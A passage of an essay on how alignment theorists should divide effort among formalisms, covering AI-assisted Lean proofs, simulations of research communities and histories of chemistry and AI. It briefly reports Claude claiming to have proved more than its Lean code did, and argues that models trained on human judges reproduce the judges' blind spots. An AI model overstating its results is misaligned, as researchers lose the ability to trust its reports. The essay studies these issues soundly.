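Everything above treats skilled human time as fixed. By late 2026, AI systems could do a good part of the work that theorists spend that time on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

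The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland reports checks he ran with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One independent checker verified the whole proof in less than half an hour.

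Checking the proof thus took about a day, but understanding it will take longer. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by saying they look forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas.

Alignment theory has its own example, a proof about stochastic and deterministic natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell had to withdraw. They had described the deterministic kind in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, and in April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. By August they had spent most of four months on the problem themselves, as they wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in their proof.

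About a year later, Lorell announced a proof in Lean after roughly a month of experimenting with language models as provers. He proved that there is a constant C such that, for any two observed variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most C times that of any other latent. His proof gave C as 1771. Other forum readers joined in with their own AI systems, and within weeks had a checked proof that C can be less than 7 and a computer proof that it must be more than 2. One of them extended the result to any number of variables.

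Several people therefore worked on one formalism at the same time and built on one another's results, which is the stacking that Soares found missing. They could do this because the theorem had a precise statement and a computer could check each contribution. Lean let them combine proofs that none of them had read closely.

The proof helped their understanding much less. Lorell declined to write it out in prose and joked that it was unfit for human company. Another researcher promised to study it if somebody reached a small constant, reasoning that a nearly tight bound would reveal more about the structure of the problem. The reader who extended the result found that he had at first bounded the error for weak natural latents when he meant to bound it for strong ones. Lean had accepted his proof because it was a valid proof of the statement about weak latents. One contributor said the theorem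 wasn't particularly important to the wider research programme.

Researchers have also used AI in work on logical induction. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a project with Anson Berns on when one logical inductor should trust another, as a model of when people can justifiably trust AI systems. The two researchers used Claude to translate existing results about deferring to somebody else's probabilities into logical induction. They found several large gaps between what Claude said it had proved and what the Lean code proved. The post's author wasn't confident that AI had sped up the work, and then spent weeks trying to understand the results. The author notes that Lean can't check whether a model describes the world well, and that impressive mathematics is no longer much evidence that somebody has thought a problem through.

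In the ten-researcher example, AI labour mostly favours spreading out over more formalisms. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50 per cent more productive at mathematics, even though it can do in minutes some tasks that used to take him hours. If that held for all ten researchers, their 100 person-years would yield the work of 150. At 50 person-years per formalism, they could finish three instead of two, which would raise their chance of a usable theory from 36 to 49 per cent.

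How much further the field could divide its people depends on how much of the work is proofs. Suppose AI did all the proofs. If proofs are 60 per cent of the work on a formalism, the work left for people falls from 50 person-years to 20, and the ten researchers can finish five formalisms, for a 67 per cent chance of success. If proofs are 80 per cent, it falls to 10 person-years, and they can finish all ten. The rest of the work is choosing definitions and judging whether they fit, and dynomight adds that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast a person can go.

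Testing a formalism also consists of that remaining work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, including deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. An AI system trained to satisfy human judges will tend to make the mistakes those judges miss. By this reasoning, AI makes theorems easy to produce much sooner than it makes tests reliable. If a large volume of impressive mathematics also lowered human judges' accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, the chance in the example would fall from 49 to 37 per cent.

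Cheap AI labour could still make a test more accurate by repeating it. If three independent assessors are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of a usable theory from 49 to 65 per cent. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI outputs to be more correlated than human ones, because the systems share weights, data and training. Three copies of one model that make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one, so the chance stays at 49 per cent. Similarly, if one model developed all ten formalisms, its blind spots would be in each of them.

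AI systems generate much better ideas when somebody can score the results. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train common failures such as deception and flattery out of a model, and measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour each method closed. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Nobody can score a definition of agency this way, so the result is encouraging for experimental work but has little bearing on theory.

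Wentworth thinks human understanding will remain the main constraint. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he expects that if powerful AI arrives soon, researchers will have to hand some of the work to AI, but progress will mostly depend on people who can tell "slop from actual progress". He and Lorell therefore plan to keep working on foundational questions until very late. He had argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that a client who doesn't understand a problem can't judge an expert's solution and may accept one that only looks right.

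Events since then support him on most points. His collaborator's success came on a theorem that the two of them had already stated precisely but failed to prove, so it shows that AI can remove a bottleneck in proving things, not that it could have invented natural latents or noticed that they were the wrong object. Resolution is betting heavily on automation but takes a similar view for now. Its founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They expect machines to acquire it eventually, and if that happened, the ten researchers would no longer be the scarce resource.

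Resolution also tries to avoid choosing between one formalism and many. It brings together Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, and it plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, several times as many as now work on agent foundations. Its research directors will each run their own area with considerable freedom, and its areas of interest include singular learning theory and agent foundations. The founders want the directors in close contact because, if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would have time for very few exchanges before it arrives.

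Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs, but experienced researchers are harder to find. Its founders admit they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everybody else, and they don't currently plan to hire beginners who need much mentoring. If the field is limited by how many people have good judgement, AI labour lets each of them test more formalisms, but their number will grow only as fast as somebody trains more.

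## What do models and experiments on research communities show?

The ten researchers in the worked example did best when they tested every formalism and then all adopted one that passed. Philosophers of science have studied whether a community would manage this without anyone directing it, mostly through computer simulations of scientists. Kevin Zollman's simulations from 2007 and 2010 are the best known.

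### How sensible scientists can settle on the worse method

In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods, such as two drugs for the same disease. Each method has a fixed success rate that the scientists don't know, and they learn about a method only when somebody uses it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler faces the same choice between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying another.

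Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe Zollman's 2010 model. Two numbers, α and β, describe a scientist's belief about a method, and her estimate of its success rate is α / (α + β). Both numbers start at random values between 0 and 4. In each round she uses the method she thinks is better 1,000 times, then adds the successes to that method's α and the failures to its β. She does the same with the results of the colleagues she is in contact with. Zollman ran the model for 10,000 rounds and then looked at what the scientists had learned.

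Method A works 50 per cent of the time and method B 50.1 per cent. Suppose one scientist starts with α = 3 and β = 1 for method B, an estimate of 0.75, and is the only person to try it. She gets 490 successes in 1,000 trials. About a quarter of 1,000-trial batches from B turn out this badly or worse. Her estimate falls to 493/1,004, or 0.491. Estimates for A hover around 0.5, so she switches to A. Nobody now uses B, so no new results arrive that would give anyone a reason to go back to it. The whole group has settled on the worse method even though every scientist reasoned correctly from the evidence.

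Zollman compared groups of scientists with different patterns of contact. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, while in a cycle, each scientist sees only the results of two neighbours. Complete networks agreed faster but settled on the worse method more often, because an unlucky batch of results for the better method lowers everyone's estimate of it at once. In a cycle, scientists further away haven't seen that batch, so some may still prefer the better method and keep testing it, and their results can later bring the others back.

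Stubborn beliefs protect a group in much the same way. A scientist who starts with α = β = 2 and sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.48. If she starts with α = β = 2,000, the same results lower it only to 0.496. A group with strong and varied starting beliefs therefore keeps testing both methods longer, even when everyone sees all the results.

But when Zollman made the scientists in his model both stubborn and poorly connected, they kept their initial differences. They learned so slowly that after 10,000 rounds the group looked as if it would never agree. Permanent diversity leaves some scientists using the worse method. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test the options and then gives way to agreement.

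### The ulcer case

Zollman illustrated the danger of early agreement with the history of peptic ulcers. In the late nineteenth century, researchers disagreed about whether bacteria or stomach acid caused them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. As Zollman tells it, Palmer's study was so convincing that researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for their work in 2005. Zollman suggests that if fewer people had read Palmer's study, somebody might have kept looking for the bacteria.

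Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer's study came out. They searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, three of them in passing, while 145 contain "acid" or a word derived from it. Since almost nobody was working on the bacterial hypothesis, Palmer's study is very unlikely to have caused researchers to abandon it.

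The sample covers only English-language papers from one database. Radomski and colleagues also give other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Many doctors thought stress caused ulcers. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved the disease, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

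Zollman's mechanism is still possible, but it has lost its main historical example, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another. They point out that as more people read a flawed study, the chance that somebody spots the flaw also rises. Palmer even cited a paper that had warned about the kind of stain he used. The scientists in Zollman's model cannot spot flaws, because they accept every result as reported.

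In the corrected history, research on acid solved a problem that everybody recognised, since it gave patients relief, but it also directed attention away from the main cause. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a paradigm to win by solving such problems.

### When less communication helps

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simpler 2007 version of the model, varying B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the group size from 4 to 100. They simulated each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was below two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51, and zero from 0.525 upwards.

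This follows from how often a batch of results misleads. When B's true rate is 0.501, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 contain fewer than 500 successes, which makes B look worse than A. That share falls to about 25 per cent at 0.51 and about 5 per cent at 0.525. Once misleading batches are rare, a group gains nothing by hiding them from some of its members.

Less communication helped only when learning was hard because the two methods were nearly equal, the group was small, or each round brought little data. Otherwise it only slowed the group down. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of simulations, after 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it every time but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

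This check weakens Zollman's result in general, but at first sight it supports the case for variety in alignment theory. The field has few researchers and few results, and outsiders can hardly tell which of its formalisms are more successful, so it falls within the narrow range of conditions where isolation can help.

However, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is strange to reduce the flow of information when the problem is too little information. Researchers could instead share everything but demand more data before they drop a theory, or keep exploring options that look worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the method they currently think inferior. The cycle does better when they do so 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network does better at 35 per cent. Soares's lead researchers follow their own intuitions whatever their colleagues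 find, so alignment theorists resemble the scientists who explore more often and lose little by talking to one another.

### What diversity costs, and when it pays

Diversity also has drawbacks, which Wu and O'Connor (2021) weigh against its benefits in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*. Time and money are limited, so researchers who work on a worse theory could have been improving a better one, and in medicine their patients may suffer as a result. Across the models they review, whatever helps a community reach the better theory generally also delays agreement. Too much diversity can split the community into camps that stop learning from each other, and disagreement that should have been temporary becomes permanent.

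Decision theorists have worked out how much a single gambler should explore when choosing among slot machines, and simple rules come close to the ideal. For example, she can usually play the machine that has paid best and occasionally try another, less often as time goes on. A research field can't easily follow such a rule, because its members choose their own topics and may disagree about which theory has done best so far.

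In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) examined how the balance depends on the problem's difficulty. In his simulation, 50 scientists move about a landscape in which each location is a research approach and its height is the importance of what it can reveal. Work at a location gradually uses up what can be learned there. Each scientist either improves her approach in small steps or moves towards a more successful colleague, and scientists differ in how much they must expect to gain before following someone.

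The table shows what share of the landscape's total value three kinds of community had collected by round 400. The smooth landscape has two large hills. The rugged one has the same hills plus 200 small bumps, where a scientist who only climbs will get stuck.

| Community | Smooth landscape | Rugged landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mostly searches alone | 40.5% | 7.4% |
| Everyone readily follows successful colleagues | 40.1% | 14.6% |
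| Scientists range from one extreme to the other | 41.1% | 12.8% |

The differences are trivial on the smooth landscape. On the rugged landscape, a community of loners collects half as much as a community of followers, because followers will cross poor ground to reach a spot where they see a colleague succeeding. But followers crowd onto one hill and, once they have used it up, often can't find the other.

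Pöyhönen's best mixture on moderately difficult landscapes was therefore mostly followers, with 10 to 20 per cent loners. One of the loners was usually on the neglected hill when the others needed it. Communities with more loners did worse. On much more rugged landscapes, no kind of community got far, and success was largely luck.

Pöyhönen found that a small amount of diversity helps on problems that are hard but not intractable. By Soares's account, alignment theory has nearly the reverse of Pöyhönen's best mixture, since almost everyone with the skill to lead research is a loner. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because followers in Pöyhönen's model can see how successful their colleagues are, while a theorist would first have to work out which formalism is the most successful.

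### Scientists with different standards of success

The scientists in Zollman's and Pöyhönen's models share one measure of success, but alignment theorists don't. Wentworth and Lorell want concepts that provably translate between two minds, Kosoy wants performance guarantees, and the researchers at Timaeus want to detect structure in real networks. A theorem can impress one of them and not the others without anyone having made a mistake.

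Michelini and Osorio (2025) model this situation in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* They represent an approach as a string of ten binary choices, such as 0110100101. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so a change that improves one approach can make another worse. Thirty scientists each start from a random approach.

In every step, a scientist changes one choice at random and keeps the change if she likes the result better. She then looks at the approaches her contacts share and adopts one if she prefers it to her own. The probability that the scientists disagree about how to score a given component is d, and when they disagree, they hold between two and five rival opinions about it. The value of d ranges from 0, where everyone has the same standards, to 1, where they disagree about every component. Michelini and Osorio measure a community's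 success by its members' average satisfaction, with each member judging by her own standards.

As in Zollman's model, when everyone had the same standards, the cycle did better in the long run than the complete network, where everybody is in contact with everybody else. When standards differed, communities did best in the complete network, with everybody sharing every approach they had tried, including those they had rejected. Under those conditions, a community with d of about 0.3 or more did better than any community with uniform standards.

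Sharing rejected work matters because one person may need what another has rejected. Suppose Ana tries approach 111, dislikes it and settles on 010. Ben would prefer 111 to anything he has found, but he never hears of it if Ana shares only what she adopted. He also misses it if she shares everything but only with Carl, who dislikes 111 too and doesn't pass it on. If Ben did learn of 111, it would be what Michelini and Osorio call "proxy serendipity", in which a scientist benefits from a discovery made by someone who was looking for something else and didn't value it.

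Alignment theory has a similar case. Wentworth and Lorell had moved on from a looser definition of natural latents, but it turned out to be part of the link to condensation. It was available because they had published the draft.

The benefits depended on how long the communities worked and how many rival opinions they could have. Mixed communities were behind for roughly the first 30 to 40 of the 150 steps, because they went on exploring while uniform communities climbed. When scientists disagreed at d = 0.3, the uniform community won if there were never more than two opinions on any point, but the mixed community won if there could be ten.

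Michelini and Osorio also tested what happens if only one standard is correct. They picked one scientist at random and judged everybody by her scores. Mixed communities then never did better than uniform ones, and the more their members disagreed, the worse they did.

This looks like a serious problem for defenders of variety, because whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend is a single question, and a formalism that doesn't help answer it has failed even if it satisfies its inventor. But the test is harsher on variety than the real situation is. In the test, everybody in a uniform community shares the chosen scientist's scores and so automatically has the correct standard. Alignment theorists who agreed on a standard today could easily agree on the wrong one, and then they would all be searching for the wrong thing.

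The test also averages over all members. If five researchers use five standards and only one is correct, four of them probably waste their time, but the field may need only one success, as long as the others can recognise it.

### Experiments with people

In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested the value of partial isolation in an experiment with people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, they asked 144 students in Montpellier to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients on a computer. The most effective cures required two separate intermediate discoveries. Each student worked alone but belonged to a group of six. Students in fully connected groups could see the whole group's solutions, while those in partially connected groups could see only the solutions of their own subset.

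ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that none of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, while 58 per cent of the partially connected groups did. The 144 students formed only 24 groups. If half were of each kind, 58 per cent is seven groups out of twelve, and the probability that all seven successes would fall in one kind of group by chance is well under one per cent.

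The students in fully connected groups copied whichever early solution looked best, so they all followed the same path. Subsets of students followed different paths and later combined what they had found. In this experiment, the fourth premise of the case for variety held, that separate work now supplies the parts of a later synthesis.

However, Derex and Boyd designed the task to have a synthesis, and all the students mixed the same six ingredients, so one subset could immediately use another's discovery. Researchers can't combine results from infra-Bayesianism and natural latents as directly.

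Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that a population accumulates the most culture when it is divided to an intermediate degree. This agrees with Zollman's result that a group can be too isolated to learn.

In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite of Derex and Boyd's result. Groups of 16 people searched online for the richest spot on a map, and each player could see what some of the others found. Well-connected groups did better, even though the researchers had chosen a kind of problem that should have favoured poorly connected ones. Wu and O'Connor cite this as a case where low connectivity was a general disadvantage, in contrast to two other experiments that found some benefit. In one of these, from 2008, poorly connected groups seemed to do better on the more difficult searches.

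Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A player who hears of a rich spot on a map can go straight there, so news is valuable and copying does little harm. A student who copies the best early cure may never make the other discovery needed for the best final cure. Whether alignment theorists should work apart would then depend on whether they are looking for one good formalism or for parts of several. In all these experiments, participants saw a score within moments of each attempt, but theorists get no such quick feedback.

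### Where the fit with alignment theory fails

In Zollman's model, scientists receive 1,000 new results every round, and those results are direct evidence about which method is better. Alignment theorists may wait years for a result, and a theorem is only weak evidence that its formalism is the right one.

Suppose a right formalism would produce an elegant theorem 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 80 per cent of the time. Someone who gives a formalism a 20 per cent chance of being right should raise that to 22 per cent after seeing one such theorem, and to only 45 per cent after seeing ten independent ones. With evidence this weak, misleading results will rarely lead the field to settle on the wrong formalism, so theorists have little need to guard against this by working apart. The bigger danger is Zollman's other failure, in which the group never agrees.

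Weak evidence is also a reason not to force agreement. If researchers agreed on a formalism now, they would be choosing by taste and reputation, and would abandon the others without having learned that they were worse. Testing the existing formalisms is therefore a better use of effort than adding or removing any.

In the models, connected researchers can read each other's results immediately and without effort. In alignment theory, readers need weeks or months to learn a formalism, so the effective network is sparse even though researchers publish openly. Without planning it, the field already has as much isolation as Zollman could recommend. Further isolation would bring the delay without much extra protection.

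The effort that reading takes also undermines the most favourable model. Michelini and Osorio found that differing standards help only if everyone is connected and shares everything, and they acknowledge that people with different standards may struggle to understand one another. Alignment theory has no shared record of abandoned ideas, and few people could read one across all six formalisms. This evidence suggests that the field has the drawbacks of differing standards and only part of the benefit. Translation theorems, plain explanations and records of dropped ideas would move it towards the conditions under which variety helps. If people can't or won't write them, the same model supports having fewer formalisms.

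The models also treat the options as comparable, and in Zollman's a success with either method is worth the same. A proof about prices for mathematical statements and a proof about the geometry of neural networks share no common measure of success, so the scientists in his model couldn't rank them. When formalisms answer different questions, a field may need both, so there is little danger of settling on the worse one, and Zollman's argument for variety doesn't apply.

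It applies best to natural latents and condensation, which address the same question, but the two overlap so much that testing one partly tests the other.

Researchers using different methods can compare their results when they work on the same problem. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams worked in isolation to turn the same observations into an image of a black hole, and they compared images only at the end. Because the teams had worked independently, their agreement was good evidence that the image was real. Alignment theorists could similarly choose one test problem that several formalisms are meant to handle, work on it separately, and set a date for comparing answers. This would keep the groups from influencing each other before the comparison without isolating them permanently.

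Finally, a simulated scientist produces a full batch of evidence alone and can change methods instantly. A theorist needs colleagues and years of work to develop a formalism enough for anyone to judge it, as the ten-researcher example showed, and loses much of that investment by switching. Both differences are reasons to support fewer formalisms than the simulations suggest. A deadline is another reason, because most of the protective effects in these models appear late. Zollman's cycles are slower than his complete networks, Michelini and Osorio's mixed communities start behind, and Pöyhönen's loners help only after the majority has used up the first hill. A theorist who expects powerful AI within five years should therefore discount these benefits much more heavily than one who expects it in thirty.

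## What happened in other young fields with many formalisms?

Simulated scientists soon learn how well their methods work, but real researchers often don't, so this section compares the models with the history of actual fields. Chemists in the nineteenth century and AI researchers in the 1980s argued over several formalisms and ended in broad agreement. Computer scientists who study concurrency (programs that run at the same time and affect one another) have had rival formalisms for about sixty years and have built useful tools without agreeing on a foundation. Psychologists keep adding concepts and questionnaires and seldom settle on any.

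### Atoms and batteries in the nineteenth century

John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 gave no way to determine how many atoms of each element a molecule contained, as he openly admitted. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. Chemists therefore couldn't work out the atomic weights without knowing the formula, which they couldn't determine without the weights. Dalton assumed the simplest combination, HO.

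Amedeo Avogadro soon proposed that water is H₂O. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, and he supposed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. The steam should then fill one volume, but it fills two. Avogadro explained this by supposing that the particles of hydrogen and oxygen gas are pairs of atoms. Most chemists found this arbitrary, partly because a popular theory held that atoms combine through opposite electric charges, and two hydrogen atoms would have the same charge.

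*Water*, Chang's (2012) lecture on his book *Is Water H2O?*, describes five systems of atomic chemistry that competed until the 1860s. Some chemists worked only with combining weights and explained little. Others explained reactions by electric charge and relied on electrolysis, which uses a current to split substances. Avogadro's followers also used gas volumes. Many organic chemists sorted molecules by which parts could replace one another, and others tried to work out the shapes of molecules.

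The systems could differ in almost everything and still match the same measurements. Silver oxide contains 13.5 grams of silver for every gram of oxygen. Leopold Gmelin wrote it as AgO, with silver atoms weighing 108 and oxygen atoms 8. Jöns Jacob Berzelius also wrote AgO, but with weights of 216 and 16, and Charles Gerhardt wrote Ag₂O, with weights of 108 and 16. All three fit the measurement, so chemists could not choose between them by further weighing.

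Organic chemistry supplied much of the missing evidence. Alexander Williamson treated alcohol as water with one hydrogen atom replaced by a group of carbon and hydrogen atoms, and ether as water with both replaced, which suggests that water has two hydrogens to replace. In his book, Chang traces how such successes led to the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form. Valency connected the organic chemists' formulas to those derived from gas volumes, and later to molecular shapes. By the 1860s chemists generally accepted H₂O. Many still doubted that atoms exist, and August Kekulé, who worked out the ring structure of benzene, considered that a question for metaphysics.

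A dispute about electrolysis lasted longer. When chemists first split water with a battery in 1800, hydrogen and oxygen bubbled up at separate wires, although both should appear in the same place if the current breaks a molecule in two. Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water is an element that combines with negative electricity to form hydrogen and with positive electricity to form oxygen. Theodor Grotthuss proposed that chains of water molecules swap partners between the wires. In the 1880s, Svante Arrhenius gave the first convincing answer, that water already contains charged fragments, or ions, and each wire collects the ones with the opposite charge. According to Chang's book, Arrhenius drew on three competing systems. Berzelius had supplied charged particles, Rudolf Clausius the idea that molecules fall apart spontaneously, and Michael Faraday a way to think about electrolysis without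 relying on electrostatic attraction.

Chang argues that variety helped these chemists in two ways. The benefits of toleration come from having several systems, since each does something the others can't and the rest remain if one fails. The benefits of interaction come from researchers combining ideas from different systems, borrowing each other's results or competing. The weight-only chemists' careful analyses are an example of toleration, since they were useful whichever formula was right, and Arrhenius's theory is an example of interaction.

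Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book, finds the division into five systems exaggerated but accepts that competition between approaches was fruitful. He attributes the success to the rivals' shared commitment to tying every claim about atoms to a laboratory procedure. The chemists disagreed about what atoms were, but they could all make ether in a laboratory. Schummer's explanation is a significant qualification for anyone who cites Chang in support of many alignment formalisms.

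Chang also claims that chemists dropped phlogiston too early. Most eighteenth-century chemists believed that phlogiston was a substance that escapes when something burns, but Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen replaced it. Kusch (2015) disputes Chang's claim in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, arguing that there was never a single phlogiston system to preserve, because its supporters disagreed even about whether phlogiston could be weighed. In France, 45 chemical authors had accepted the core of Lavoisier's theory by 1789 and another 24 did so in the 1790s, while six kept resisting. Chang lists opponents but doesn't examine why anyone converted. Kusch thinks the converts had good reasons, including how far they trusted each side's experimental record.

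Kusch's own example, taken from the historian Karl Hufbauer, is the end of the dispute in Germany. In 1790 and 1791 several defenders of phlogiston said that fresh mercury calx (now called mercury oxide) gives off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water. When others kept finding oxygen, the defenders proposed a stricter test, in which the chemist first drives out all the water and then heats the calx to recover the metal. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt, a supporter of Lavoisier, ran experiments of this kind in front of more than a dozen witnesses. He used some calx his opponents had sent him and offered them his own. The oxygen weighed exactly as much as the calx had lost, and within months most of the opposition had given up.

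The defenders could have gone on saying that the calx was still damp, but the experiment persuaded them because they had helped design it and both sides had agreed beforehand that it mattered. Kusch's criticism barely affects the history of atomic weights, but it does weaken the general advice to keep every serious rival alive. A field may have good grounds for dropping one, and the Germans reached theirs in about three years, whereas the formula of water took half a century to settle.

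### Reasoning under uncertainty in AI

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules from doctors. Most of the rules were uncertain, so the program needed a way to combine them. Probability theory was the obvious candidate, but many AI researchers considered it impractical because a complete probability distribution over 30 yes-or-no facts contains more than a billion numbers, far more than any doctor could supply.

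Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan instead gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1 to measure how strongly the evidence supported or opposed a conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y − xy, so 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had developed a theory in which someone can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. A person who knows nothing about a coin puts all their belief on "heads or tails" and none on either outcome alone. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic, from 1965, gave statements such as "the patient is tall" a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

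By the mid-1980s all of these had active supporters, and advocates of ordinary probability were on the defensive. Peter Cheeseman titled his 1985 paper *In Defense of Probability*. That year the rival camps began meeting at an annual workshop on uncertainty in AI, where they at least heard one another's objections.

One objection to certainty factors was that they can count evidence from a common source more than once. In his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Judea Pearl gave the example of several news reports about the Chernobyl disaster that turn out to rely on one telephone interview. Suppose three reports each have a certainty factor of 0.6. The combination rule gives 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, but if they all repeat the same interview the answer should stay at 0.6. The program can't detect the repetition because each rule fires without any information about where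 the other evidence came from.

David Heckerman explained the fault in the mid-1980s with what amounts to a theorem translating certainty factors into probability. The likelihood ratio λ is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. If the certainty factor for evidence in favour is defined as 1 − 1/λ, factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 5, and 1 − 1/5 is 0.8, the same as MYCIN's answer. The formula is therefore ordinary probability with the hidden assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the conclusion is true.

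The translation also shows that the factor leaves out how probable the diagnosis was before the evidence. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 83 per cent but a probability of 1 per cent only to about 5 per cent. A doctor who reads 0.8 as strong confidence in the diagnosis will greatly overestimate the probability of a rare disease.

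In Zadeh's well-known counterexample to Dempster–Shafer theory, one doctor is 99 per cent sure of meningitis, another is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting parts of the two opinions and rescales the rest, so it concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. But Bayes' theorem gives the same result if the doctors' numbers are likelihoods, because each doctor has ruled out the other's diagnosis. The example therefore shows the danger of assigning zero to a diagnosis that might be true. Researchers could have gone on trading such puzzles for a long time.

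Probability won mainly because Pearl and others answered the objection that had driven people away from it, which was that it required too many numbers and too much calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable needs probabilities only for the combinations of its direct causes. If 30 yes-or-no variables have at most three direct causes each, 240 numbers are enough. Pearl found fast ways to update beliefs in networks without loops, and Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method for more general networks in 1988. Gregory Cooper soon proved that exact calculation can still be impractically slow for some networks, but it was manageable for many of those used in practice.

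Networks also handled patterns that rules got wrong. Suppose an alarm rings whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake, which have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about a third. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that probability falls back to 0.1 per cent, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Under the rule "if the alarm rings, suspect a burglary", the suspicion would remain unless somebody wrote an exception for earthquakes.

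Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Despite such philosophical arguments, AI researchers abandoned probability in the 1970s. They returned to it when it could solve the problem they already had, which is close to Kuhn's account of how a school wins. It also helped that competing methods could be tested on the same cases. Heckerman compared three methods on a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease, and a simple use of Bayes' theorem did best.

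The losing theories didn't all disappear. Engineers kept using fuzzy logic in control systems. It describes matters of degree, such as how far a room counts as warm, so it never competed directly with probability on questions such as how likely an infection is. Dempster and Shafer's theory kept specialist users, and its degrees of belief can serve as lower bounds on a probability, much like the lower bounds given by the credal sets behind infra-Bayesianism. The debate of the 1980s settled what most AI programs would use, but not how to represent a complete lack of knowledge, a question Kosoy and Appel took up decades later.

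### Concurrency theory

When two people try to buy the last seat on a flight at the same moment, whether the airline sells it twice depends on the order in which two programs read and change a record. The number of possible orders grows extremely quickly with the programs' length. Carl Adam Petri began a mathematical theory of systems of interacting programs in the 1960s with diagrams now called Petri nets. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Tony Hoare, Robin Milner and others invented process calculi, which describe them with a few algebraic symbols. Many more calculi followed, including some for systems whose connections change and some for programs that move between computers.

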